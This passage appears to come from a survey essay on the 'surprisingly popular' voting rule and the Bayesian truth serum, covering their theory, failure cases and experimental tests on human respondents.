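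A respondent's confidence combines what everybody already knew with what she has learned herself, and the organiser can't separate the two. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, attribute a similar result to Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky. Without strong assumptions about the signals people receive, the organiser can't learn the truth from their beliefs about the question alone, even if he asks infinitely many people.

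*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) sets a more modest goal for an organiser who has only forecasts. It looks for ways of combining them that limit how much worse he can do than an expert who also knows everyone's private signals and how those signals arise. Under the surprisingly popular rule, the organiser instead asks respondents for additional information.

### The guarantee

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, under these assumptions. The group is infinitely large. Its members share a common prior and know how people would vote in each possible world. Given the truth, their private signals are independent. Everyone votes for the answer they consider more likely, and at least some people vote for the wrong one.

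The proof relies on two facts. The first is that an answer gets more votes if it is correct than if it isn't. People who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote against it do, so each vote for it is evidence in its favour. By Bayes' rule, evidence for an answer is more likely to appear when the answer is correct. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets 1/3 of the votes if it is correct and 1/21 if it isn't.

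The other fact is that every prediction lies between the vote shares in the two worlds, because each respondent averages them. The correct answer's actual share is the higher of its two possible shares, so anyone who gives any weight to the other world predicts too low a share for the correct answer. Only respondents who are certain of the truth predict the share exactly, so the average prediction is too low.

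The same reasoning corrects the panel that voted 70 to 30 that an expensive painting was "cheap". The 30 people who voted "expensive" would predict that about 20% of the panel would agree with them, and the other 70 would predict about 4%. The average prediction is about 9%, but 30% voted "expensive", so the verdict is "expensive". If the painting were cheap, "expensive" would get about 2% of the votes, less than the predicted 4% or so, and the verdict would be "cheap".

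The proof also works if people vote by a different threshold. Suppose the sign were less reliable, so that 10% of the panel would think they saw it on a cheap painting. A person who saw it would then put the chance of a high price at only 25%. Everyone would vote "cheap" and expect a unanimous vote, so there would be no gap between the actual and predicted votes. But the organiser could ask people to vote "expensive" if they put the chance above 15%. If the painting is expensive, 30% would vote that way, more than the average prediction of 13%.

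Respondents don't have to do the averaging perfectly. Suppose each person in the Philadelphia example predicts the yes vote in the world she thinks more likely. Yes voters would then predict 95% and no voters 67%, for an average of 86%. If respondents all ignored their own evidence and averaged the worlds using the prior, they would all predict 83%. In both cases the average prediction is above the actual 67%, so "no" is still the surprisingly popular answer.

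Real groups are finite, so a small gap between actual and predicted votes can have the wrong sign by chance. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who answered questions with randomly chosen priors and vote shares. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time. The surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large groups and usually right in small ones. But in simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only about 40% of the time, so a real experiment of that size could easily miss it.

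### Difference or ratio

With three or more answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so the organiser needs a way to choose between them. He could choose the answer with the largest difference between votes and predictions, or the one with the largest ratio of votes to predictions. These two rules can lead to different choices, as in this invented example.

| Answer | Votes | Average prediction | Difference | Ratio |
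|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | +10 points | 1.25 |
| B | 15% | 8% | +7 points | 1.88 |
| C | 35% | 52% | −17 points | 0.67 |

A has the larger difference and B has the higher ratio. An answer that hardly anyone predicts can have a very high ratio after a few votes, but it needs many votes to have a large difference.

With two answers, the difference and the ratio always give the same answer if both use the ordinary average of the predictions. The truth serum's information score uses the geometric mean instead, so even with two answers, the one with the higher information score is not always the surprisingly popular one. Suppose half the group predict 1% for yes, the other half predict 80%, and 30% vote yes. That is less than the ordinary average of 40.5%, so the surprisingly popular answer is no. But the geometric mean for yes is only 9%, and yes has the higher information score.

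### A guarantee for several answers

For questions with more than two answers, Prelec and colleagues prove a result about a different quantity, called the prediction-normalised vote. The organiser works out what share of the vote each answer would be expected to get under the common prior, before the truth affected what people saw. The organiser then divides each answer's actual share by its expected share and chooses the answer with the highest ratio.

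He can work out the earlier shares from the predictions. In the Philadelphia example, yes voters predict 1/7 for no, and no voters predict 5/7 for yes. If you pick two respondents at random, the chance of a yes followed by a no equals the chance of a no followed by a yes. So the earlier share of yes votes times 1/7 equals the earlier share of no votes times 5/7. The earlier yes share is therefore five times the no share, which makes them 5/6 and 1/6. The normalised votes are 2/3 ÷ 5/6, or 0.8, for yes, and 1/3 ÷ 1/6, or 2, for no.

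For any number of answers, the formula for answer k is

V(k) = x_k × (p_k1/p_1k + p_k2/p_2k + … + p_km/p_mk)

where x_k is the actual share of votes for k, and p_ki is the share that people who voted for k predict for answer i.

Each answer's normalised vote is proportional to the probability that its voters gave to the correct answer. In the example, yes voters gave it 1/3 and no voters gave it 5/6, which is the same ratio as 0.8 to 2. The method therefore chooses the answer of the group that would be least surprised to learn the truth.

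This works only if the people who vote for the correct answer are also the ones who give it the highest probability. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails.

| Respondent's vote | Probability she gives to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| B | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| C | 44% | 6% | 50% |

Everyone votes for the answer they think most likely, but the people who vote for B and C think A is more probable than A's own voters do. If A is correct, the normalised votes select B. Comparing votes with predictions also fails. On these figures, A would get 31.0% of the votes against an average prediction of 33.3%, while B and C would each get about one percentage point more than predicted, so only the two wrong answers would be surprisingly popular.

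The correct answer may also get no votes. Prelec and colleagues describe three equally likely coins. One lands heads two-thirds of the time, one lands tails two-thirds of the time, and one is fair. Each respondent sees one toss of the same coin and is asked which coin it is. Those who see heads think the heads coin is most likely, and those who see tails think the tails coin is, so nobody will vote for the fair coin even if it is the correct answer.

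The organiser can still find the answer if he asks people what they saw, what they predict others saw, and how probable they think each coin is. He can use their probabilities and predictions to calculate how often each coin lands heads. About half of them report heads, so he can conclude that the coin is fair. But this requires people to report their evidence separately from their answer, which is much easier with a coin toss than with an opinion about ethics. Chen and colleagues argue that if people understood the possible signals this well, it would be easier to ask them directly how common each signal is in each world.

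### When informed people expect others to be informed

The Philadelphia example works partly because the people who know the capital also realise that many others don't. McCoy warns that the rule could fail if a well-informed minority wrongly believed that most people shared its knowledge, a tendency psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

In the example, the no voters correctly expect a 71% yes vote. For the rule to choose yes, they would have to be wrong enough to expect less than 29%, which would bring the average prediction below the actual yes vote of 67%.

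This can happen even if nobody is biased. The guarantee assumes only one possible world for each answer, but a fact can be famous or obscure, and respondents may not know which. Suppose they consider three worlds possible.

| Possible world | Prior chance | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes is correct | 40% | 90% |
| No is correct and most people know it | 30% | 10% |
| No is correct and few people know it | 30% | 80% |

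By Bayes' rule, someone who votes no should think there is a 73% chance that she is in the second world, because most no votes come from there. She predicts that only 30% will vote yes, while a yes voter predicts 82%. If the fact is in fact obscure, 80% vote yes and the average prediction is 72%, so yes is both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one, but it is wrong. This happens even though everyone has reasoned correctly from a shared prior, because the people who knew the truth also had the most reason to think that others knew it.

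### When people underestimate a mistaken group

People can also make the opposite error and predict too few votes for a wrong answer. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to the sect, and everyone else expects only 0.1% of people to say this. The surprisingly popular answer is then that the world will end tomorrow.

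McCoy suggests two ways to describe the failure. One is that the sect's members have information that others lack, but the information is false. The other is that the assumption of shared knowledge has failed, because people outside the sect misjudge how likely anyone is to receive such a message. In either case, the votes and predictions would be the same if the 1% were experts whom the public had overlooked.

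This is a problem for any question on which people hold unusual views for reasons unrelated to the truth. The rule will favour those views if outsiders have never heard of them, since outsiders will underestimate how many people hold them, but not if outsiders know how common they are.

The rule also selects an answer when nobody knows anything about the question. If people are only guessing, the vote is the same whichever answer is correct, and accurate predictions would match it. Any gap between the vote and the predictions is then due to chance or to errors in the predictions, but it still determines which answer the rule selects.

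### Predictions pulled towards 50:50

Some respondents will find it hard to predict the vote and simply answer 50%. If everyone does this, the surprisingly popular answer is whichever answer gets more than half the votes, so the rule is the same as majority voting.

If only some people predict 50%, the effect depends on how many. In the Philadelphia example, the average prediction for yes is 81% and the actual vote is 67%. If a quarter of the yes voters and a quarter of the no voters predicted 50% instead, the average would drop to 73%, and no would still win. If half of each group did so, the average would drop to 65%, and yes would win. The verdict changes when about 46% of each group predicts 50%.

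This kind of error can only move the verdict towards the majority's answer. For Columbia, it would raise the average prediction from 42% towards 50%, still well below the actual 67%. More generally, if the majority's answer is already more popular than predicted, mixing in predictions of 50% can't reverse the result, because the majority's share is also above 50%. Such predictions can, however, prevent the rule from choosing the minority's answer when the majority is wrong.

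Uninformative predictions are common in practice. McCoy reports that 56% of individual predictions in a study of trivia questions were between 40% and 60%, compared with 19% when art professionals predicted each other's judgments about prices. If a study finds that the rule does no better than majority voting, this may be because its respondents made few informative predictions.

### What "the best answer" means

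Prelec and colleagues claim that the rule selects the "best answer in light of available evidence". In their model, this is the true answer, because each respondent has an independent piece of evidence and an unlimited supply of such evidence is enough to settle the question.

Outside the model, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong. Suppose a forger has added a famous signature to a cheap painting, and 30% of the panel recognise it. They vote "expensive", and the rest predict few such votes because they don't expect many people to see a sign of value on a cheap painting. The votes and predictions are the same as for a painting that really is expensive, so the method selects "expensive" here too. The 30% made correlated errors because they all relied on the same forged signature.

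Prelec and colleagues suggest stating this limitation in the question. Instead of asking whether global temperature will rise by more than a certain amount, the organiser can ask whether current evidence makes such a rise more likely than not. The verdict can then be correct even if the forecast turns out wrong. For a question that nobody will ever be able to check, this may be the most an organiser can reasonably ask.

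The verdict also depends on how well the respondents have understood their evidence. A decisive argument that none of them has thought of can't affect their votes. The rule also doesn't give a probability that its answer is right. McCoy developed a more complex statistical model partly to provide one.

### Working out how people would vote in each world

Chen and colleagues propose a method called population-mean-based aggregation, which uses predictions differently. The organiser calculates what the group would have reported in each possible world and looks for the world that matches what the group did report, rather than checking whether an answer was more popular than predicted.

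The simplest version needs only votes from most people, plus a probability and a vote prediction from one yes voter and one no voter. In the Philadelphia example, let u be the share who would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and w the share who would vote yes if it weren't. The yes voter gives a probability of 2/3 to yes and predicts a yes vote of 6/7. The no voter gives it 1/6 and predicts 5/7. The organiser therefore has two equations:

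2/3 × u + 1/3 × w = 6/7

1/6 × u + 5/6 × w = 5/7

The solution is u = 20/21 and w = 2/3. The actual yes vote was 2/3, so Philadelphia is not the capital. The organiser has recovered both vote shares without knowing the prior.

The full version uses everyone's probabilities instead of their votes, and it works for any finite number of possible worlds. The organiser needs at least as many respondents with suitably different beliefs as there are worlds, because each of these respondents supplies an equation. They also predict the average probability that the group will give to each answer. In a large group, this method would correctly choose A in the three-answer example above.

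Chen and colleagues also relax the assumption that everyone's evidence is independent. Each person's evidence may be closely related to that of a limited number of others, such as friends who share information, as long as it is nearly independent of everyone else's. They note that even this weaker assumption would be unrealistic in politics if everyone relied on the same few unreliable news sources. So their method doesn't solve the problem of the forged signature either.

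Another version, which again requires independent signals, allows respondents to be wrong about how others will answer. In the Philadelphia example, the average probability given to yes would be 64% if yes were correct and 50% if it weren't. Individual respondents can be badly mistaken about these figures if their errors cancel out. If the errors don't cancel, the method still works as long as the average errors about the two figures add up to less than 14 points, the difference between the figures. Respondents must still interpret their own evidence correctly.

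These results are all about large groups. In a small group, the organiser might not be able to work out the right answer even if everyone reasons perfectly and he can ask as many questions as he likes. Chen and colleagues describe two people, one of whom puts the chance of yes at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The organiser asks each of them what the other believes, what the other thinks she believes, and so on. However many rounds he chooses, the same replies could come from two different situations. In one, the two people's combined evidence makes yes and no equally likely, and in the other it proves that the answer is no. To tell the situations apart, he would need their answers to infinitely many such questions.

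## Tests on people with questions whose answers are known

The guarantee for the surprisingly popular rule assumes an infinitely large group of people who reason by Bayes' rule. Real groups are small and reason less well, so researchers have tested the rule on questions whose answers are known. They hide the answers from the respondents, apply the rule to the votes and vote predictions, and count how often it is right. They usually compare the results with a majority vote of the same people.

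### The 2017 studies

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question.

| Questions | Respondents | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 state capitals | 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 other people at MIT, in separate surveys | True or false |
| 80 general-knowledge statements | 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks | True or false |
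| 80 skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | Benign or malignant |
| 90 twentieth-century artworks | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students with no training in art, in separate surveys | Worth more or less than $30,000 |

Each statement about a capital named the state's largest city, as in "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama". Such statements are tempting to believe but usually false, because most states have their capital elsewhere. Biopsies had already established the diagnosis for each lesion.

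The seven surveys produced 490 verdicts to check. The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions about capitals alone, it made 48% fewer.

Some of the surveys also asked respondents how confident they were. An organiser can weight the votes by confidence or choose the answer whose supporters are most confident on average. Prelec and colleagues report that their rule made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the most confident supporters, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They say these comparisons cover 290 questions, but the three surveys that asked about confidence contained only 210. McCoy, who analyses the same surveys in his thesis, uses 210 and gives reductions of 21.1% and 22.2%, of which the second is still not significant (p = 0.07).

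Counting errors can make a method look better than it is if one answer is usually correct. If 80% of the artworks in a set were cheap, a method that called all of them cheap would be right 80% of the time, even though it couldn't tell cheap works from expensive ones. Prelec and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that does no better than chance, given how often the method gives each answer. The surprisingly popular rule had the highest kappa in all seven surveys.

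Three groups judged the same capitals, so McCoy could also check whether each method repeated its mistakes. Majority voting got a number of states wrong all three times. The surprisingly popular rule got a few different states wrong each time. This suggests that the majority's errors came from misconceptions shared by all three groups, while many of the rule's errors were due to chance. A larger group should reduce chance errors but wouldn't remove a shared misconception.

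### Why the rule helped less with general knowledge

On the general-knowledge questions, the rule made only 14% fewer errors than the majority, although there were many errors to correct. Prelec and colleagues had used two pilot surveys to choose the 80 questions, and in those pilots the majority was wrong about 39 of them.

The problem was the vote predictions, which averaged between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other surveys. When predictions are this close to an even split, the rule can overturn only narrow majorities.

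McCoy compares the predictions of people on each side.

| Survey | Answer | Predicted share, from people who gave this answer | Predicted share, from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | True | 73% | 49% |
| General knowledge | True | 59% | 45% |
| Skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% |
| Art, students | Expensive | 46% | 22% |
| Art, professionals | Expensive | 53% | 14% |

In every survey, people who gave an answer expected it to be more common than people who gave the other answer did, as the theory predicts. But on general knowledge, the two groups' predictions differed by only 14 points, and both were close to an even split.

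The questions may have been the cause, since it is hard to guess how many strangers know that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. Another cause may have been the respondents, who earned a flat $5 and took an average of 17 seconds to vote, rate their confidence and predict the vote. In two of the capitals surveys, by contrast, the most accurate predictors won a bonus. The general-knowledge survey was also the only one on Mechanical Turk, so its results can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the respondents.

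### Finding the expensive paintings

Both art panels were reluctant to call anything expensive, and the majority vote made this bias worse. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

McCoy's averages show roughly where the lower figure comes from. Suppose that a share s of the professionals vote "expensive". They predict that 53% will do so, and the others predict 14%, so the average prediction is

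0.53 × s + 0.14 × (1 − s)

The share of votes is greater than this whenever s is above 23%. For the students, the threshold is 29%. Both figures are approximate because people's predictions varied between pictures.

A fixed threshold of 25% might have worked about as well for these pictures, but the organiser would have needed to know some of the prices to choose it, and he would have needed a different threshold for skin lesions. With the vote predictions, he can set a threshold for each question without needing an answer key.

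A lower threshold could help only because the votes for "expensive" were not random. Fourteen of the 20 professionals and 5 of the 20 students were significantly more likely to call a picture expensive if its price was higher. The rule removed the bias towards low prices and distinguished expensive pictures from cheap ones about as well as the best individuals in each panel. The organiser could not have known in advance who those individuals were.

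### Why small studies can miss the effect

The surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority's answer too, so most test questions don't help show which method is better. In the simulations with ideal respondents, the majority made only about seven errors in every 50 questions. Even if the rule corrected five of those seven and made no new errors, the result would not be statistically significant under the test that Prelec and colleagues used for their real data. If two equally good methods disagreed on five questions, one or the other would be right on all five by chance one time in 16.

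This helps explain why the rule's advantage was significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies of that size. McCoy adds that the majority did significantly better than the rule in none of them.

A test is more informative if it includes many close votes. In the simulations, a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time, but a majority of 55% was right only slightly more than half the time.

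### Football, elections and basketball

Forecasts are a harder test than questions about state capitals, which anyone can look up, because nobody knows the answer to a forecast when they vote. Everyone finds out soon afterwards.

In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi report results for all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 American football season. Each week, 100 Mechanical Turk workers predicted the winners and estimated how many others would agree with them. The main analysis used only the 12 to 33 workers a week who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable". Lee and colleagues chose this group after seeing how accurate each group was.

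They originally reported that the rule had predicted 174 games correctly, slightly more than the majority vote. Another researcher, Marcellin Martinie, alerted them to errors in their analysis, and the corrected figure is 170. The majority vote of the same workers did slightly better, with 172.5, counting ties as half. The majority vote of 94 media experts also got 172.5, though the rule did better than 69 of those experts individually.

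In one of their examples, a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of the self-described experts picked the Browns and the group predicted on average that 20% would, so the rule chose the Browns. The Steelers won. In a group of 12 to 33 people, one vote changes the result by 3 to 8 percentage points, so the rule would have chosen the Steelers if one person had switched from the Browns to the Steelers.

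Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more forecasting tests and registered their plans in advance. Psychology students predicted 216 football games. Mechanical Turk workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, five days before the vote. Respondents recruited mostly from online forums about basketball and sports betting predicted 465 basketball games. The researchers also quizzed everyone on the subject to identify experts by their scores rather than by what people said about themselves.

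| Respondents | Majority vote correct | Confidence-weighted vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct | Change in errors, compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | +6% |
| Football, high quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | −3% |
| Elections, all workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | −4% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | +24% |
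| Elections, high quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | −16% |
| Basketball, all respondents | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | −4% |

The rule was the best of the three methods among people with high quiz scores and among the basketball fans, who did far better on their quiz than students or Mechanical Turk workers. But in these three groups, it made 12.5 more correct forecasts than the majority vote, out of 791. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes forecasts with statistical models, did better than the rule in all three tests.

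Rutchick and colleagues expected the rule to work best with experts, who should be better at judging both the question and how many other people share their knowledge. The poor result for self-described experts may be partly due to the small size of the group. Only 32 people were in it, and each predicted 25 of the 110 races, which gave about seven votes per race. The group with high quiz scores had about 26 votes per race.

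The nature of forecasting may also partly explain the smaller gains. Knowing that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania settles the question, while knowing about a football injury that others have missed only makes one result somewhat more likely. Most of the information useful for predicting a game or an election, such as past results and polls, is also public, so a minority has less private evidence for the rule to detect.

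### Rankings

Predicting how others will vote is much harder when the answer is a ranking. There are 24 ways to order four countries by population, and few people could estimate what share of a group will choose each one.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), Hosseini, Shah and colleagues found that they could ask respondents for much less. In the most detailed version of their survey, a respondent ranked four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by price, then gave the ranking she thought would be most common. The researchers then used the votes and predictions to decide which item in each pair should rank higher.

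Hosseini and colleagues put 60 of these questions to 720 Mechanical Turk workers. Individual workers chose the wrong item for first place about 75% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Their predictions of the most popular choice were about as inaccurate. But combining the votes with the predictions produced significantly fewer errors. The combination also did better than standard voting rules that used only the votes, even though those rules had three times as many votes.

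Asking for more detail in the predictions helped more than asking for more detail in the votes. Results were better when workers named one country and predicted how all four would rank by votes than when they ranked the four themselves and predicted only the most common first choice. This also shows that workers on Mechanical Turk can make useful predictions, at least when they aren't asked for percentages.

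However, a predicted order has to be converted into a percentage before the formula can use it. Hosseini and colleagues chose the two numbers this requires by trying different values on 15 questions and comparing the results with the correct answers. For questions without an answer key, an organiser would have to take these numbers from another set of questions and hope they still worked.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended the approach to lists of 36 countries, films or paintings. Each of their 432 Mechanical Turk workers saw only five items from a list at a time. The results were best when the researchers used the predictions to correct the ranking within each set of five before combining the rankings. The results were worse when they combined all the votes first, and the Schulze method, a standard voting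 rule, then matched them without using any predictions. The gains were largest for paintings, the subject that needed the most specialised knowledge. Accuracy fell only slightly when workers picked two of the five items instead of ranking them, and predicted the two that other workers would pick.

The same experiment provides some evidence about why the rule works. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan fitted a statistical model that classified fewer than 20% of the workers as experts and the rest as non-experts. The experts' votes were close to the true ranking, but their predictions of other people's votes were further from it, so they seemed to know that others would be wrong. The non-experts' votes and predictions were both far from the truth.

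The researchers also used the answer key to design this study. They chose each set of five so that neighbouring items were six places apart in the true ranking, and they had found in trials that wider gaps generally improved the results. An organiser who didn't know the true ranking couldn't space the items this way. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) adds that researchers don't yet fully understand when these methods will find the true ranking, or how many respondents they need.

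### Other ways to use people's predictions

In the MIT News article *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec said that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". Several methods give them this attention, and some of these ask each respondent for a probability instead of a vote, along with a prediction of the group's average probability.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the wisdom of crowds when information is shared*, adjust the group's average estimate. They raise it if it is higher than people predicted and reduce it if it is lower. In the simplest version, the adjustment equals the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction. They reason that what everyone knows influences people's predictions of each other's estimates even more than their own estimates, so the gap shows which way their private evidence points.

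Martinie, Wilkening and Howe use the predictions to look for experts. They give a respondent more weight the further her own probability is from the average she expects. Someone who expects the group to disagree with her probably has evidence that she thinks others lack.

The invented figures for the Philadelphia and Columbia questions show how both methods work. For both questions, two-thirds of the group give "yes" a probability of 67% and the rest give it 17%, so the average is 50% and favours neither answer. But ideal respondents would predict different averages for the two questions. Yes voters would predict 60% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, while no voters would predict 52% for Philadelphia and 29% for Columbia.

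| Method | Probability that Philadelphia is the capital | Probability that Columbia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 50% | 50% |
| Palley and Soll's adjustment | 43% | 62.5% |
| Martinie, Wilkening and Howe's weights | 31% | 57% |

Both methods favor the correct answer on both questions. On the Philadelphia question, each person who voted no gets five times the weight of each person who voted yes, because the no voters' own probability is 36 points from the average they expect, compared with 7 points for the yes voters.

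McCoy developed a statistical model that infers which possible worlds could have produced the votes and predictions, allowing for mistakes in both. If the same people answer many questions, the model can also estimate how likely each person is to have the right evidence, and therefore whom to trust. The surprisingly popular rule treats every question separately, so it can be used on a single question but ignores this information.

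The choice of method depends partly on what people can report. Palley and Soll's adjustment works for quantities such as a price or a weight, where there may be no yes-or-no vote to count. McCoy's model has an advantage when a group answers a long series of related questions. If people can say only which answer they favour and how many others will agree, the organiser can still use the surprisingly popular rule.

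Which method works best also depends on who is answering. Confidence-weighted voting did better than the surprisingly popular rule among the football students as a whole, but the rule did better among those with high quiz scores. When Lee and colleagues relied on self-described experts, majority voting did at least as well as either method.

### When nobody can identify the experts

These tests show that vote predictions can help a group find the right answer when some members know it, or at least know more than the rest. The advantage was largest for state capitals, where a minority can be certain of the answer and also realise that most people will get it wrong. It was much smaller for sports results, which nobody knows beforehand. Ethical questions may be more like sports results in this respect, except that their answers are never revealed later.

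Choosing the respondents is also a problem. In the football and election tests, the rule's success depended on picking people by their scores on quizzes whose questions had correct answers. An organiser could quiz philosophers on the literature about free will, but their scores would measure how well they knew the arguments, and it is much less clear that the highest scorers would be the most likely to be right about free will.

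## Tests on people with questions whose answers cannot be checked

The tests with answer keys measured whether a group found the truth, but the Bayesian truth serum is meant to get honest answers about opinions and private behaviour. Researchers can't look up whether someone has heard of a film or altered their own data, but they can measure honesty indirectly.

A researcher can test for honesty by planting false items. If a survey asks which films people know and one of them doesn't exist, anyone who claims to know it is lying, careless or mistaken. She can also ask about something with a known overall frequency. If thousands of people toss coins and report far fewer than half tails, some of them are lying, although she can't tell who from the total. A third method is to pay one randomly chosen group according to the truth serum and another a flat fee, then compare their answers. This works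 for any question, but she has to know which way people are tempted to lie before she can call a change an improvement.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms from subjects such as art, history and philosophy. A third of them were invented. Participants said whether they recognised each item and estimated how many others would claim to recognise it.

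Some participants earned an extra 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Some also heard that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor would reward honesty, and that the top-scoring third of them would get $25 each. The researchers did not explain the formula. A randomly chosen third of the other participants also got $25 each.

A second experiment, with 117 students, raised the bonus to 25 cents per item. The truth-serum groups now earned $1.50 times the information score of each answer and saw the payment immediately.

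| Group | Real items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Real items claimed, second experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no truth serum | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus for each claim | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The bonus alone more than doubled the false claims. People given both the bonus and the truth serum made fewer false claims than people given no bonus, and they claimed about as many real items.

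False claims also scored badly, even though the formula doesn't use information about which items are invented. In the first experiment's truth-serum group without the bonus, claiming to know an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored +0.34. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the group that had only the bonus, false claims scored higher than denials (+0.23 against +0.08). The proof guarantees that honest answers will score higher on average only when the other respondents are honest, and many in this group were not.

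Some false claims were probably sincere. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth-serum group claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Neither exists, but both resemble real things, and paying people to be honest can't correct a mistake they don't know they are making.

The truth serum also did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. In an experiment with 70 people, all paid 15 cents per claim, those who signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth-serum group. The experiment had no group that received neither treatment, so it doesn't show whether the oath helped at all.

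### The payment or the promise

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers told respondents that honest answers would earn them more money. This announcement alone might have changed the answers, regardless of what the researchers then paid. Lehmann argues that most studies presented as tests of the truth serum actually test the announcement.

Weaver and Prelec therefore ran one experiment without it. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and on those of earlier respondents. After each of 60 items, the participants saw what they had earned, so they could discover that claiming to know unfamiliar names usually lost them money. Overall, they claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier group without the truth serum and 13% in the earlier group with it. Their false claims became less common as the survey went on.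 In the last quarter, they made fewer than either earlier group, although only the difference from the group without the truth serum was statistically significant.

This is some evidence that the payments themselves matter, though Lehmann considers it weak. The sample was tiny, and the participants made no vote predictions, so the researchers had to take the payments from the second experiment. The participants also had 60 similar questions to learn from, which someone who answers a single question about free will does not.

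The other experiments give mixed evidence of learning. In the second experiment, the group with both the truth serum and the bonus became about 18 percentage points less likely to make false claims over the course of the survey. In the oath experiment, the truth-serum group also had a bonus and saw its payments, but it showed no clear trend.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) used much larger groups to try to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of the scores. In their first experiment, 3,854 workers on Mechanical Turk each tossed a coin five times and earned one cent for every head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the ordinary group and 47% in a group told about a truth-detecting algorithm and a bonus for the top third of scores. The second figure is closer to the 50% expected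 from honest reports.

About 3,000 workers then rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. One group was only told about the algorithm, while another also saw the current score next to each possible answer. Both groups exaggerated less than workers who were told nothing about it. Seeing the scores made no significant difference to how often workers reported each number, although it brought the totals of their five rolls somewhat closer to what honest reports would produce. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that telling workers about the algorithm may have worked only as a threat, and that the threat of an angry god might have the same effect.

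Lehmann objects that coins and dice are a poor test of the truth serum because everyone already knows how often each result occurs. In such cases, the formula gives people hardly any reason to be honest, so the announcement probably caused most of the increase in honesty.

He also criticises the common practice of giving a bonus only to the highest scorers. If pay rises steadily with the score, a respondent should give the answer with the highest average score. If she has to finish in the top third to earn a bonus, she may do better with an answer that will score either very well or very badly.

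### Psychologists and their own research

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum for questions that people have an obvious reason to answer dishonestly. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded.

The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individual respondents and donated to charity instead. One group heard that honest answers would increase the donation to a charity of their choice, with the truth serum determining the amount. The other group heard only that there would be a donation. These are the results for five of the ten practices.

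| Practice | Admitted without truth serum | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Failing to report all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

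Only the differences for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after a correction for ten comparisons. Across the practices other than falsifying data, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The increases tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, but this pattern was much weaker when falsifying data was excluded.

Respondents also estimated how common each practice was among other psychologists, and the two groups gave similar estimates. That fits the idea that the truth serum made people more candid, since they had less reason to lie about their colleagues than about themselves.

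The researchers then tried to estimate how many psychologists had actually engaged in each practice. They took the geometric mean of three figures: the admission rate, the respondents' average estimate of how common the practice was, and the admission rate divided by the share of guilty psychologists whom respondents expected to confess. If 20% confess and respondents think half of the guilty would, the third figure is 40%. For falsifying data, the combined estimate was 9%, but only 1.7% of the truth-serum group had admitted it, so most of the estimate comes from what respondents thought about their colleagues.

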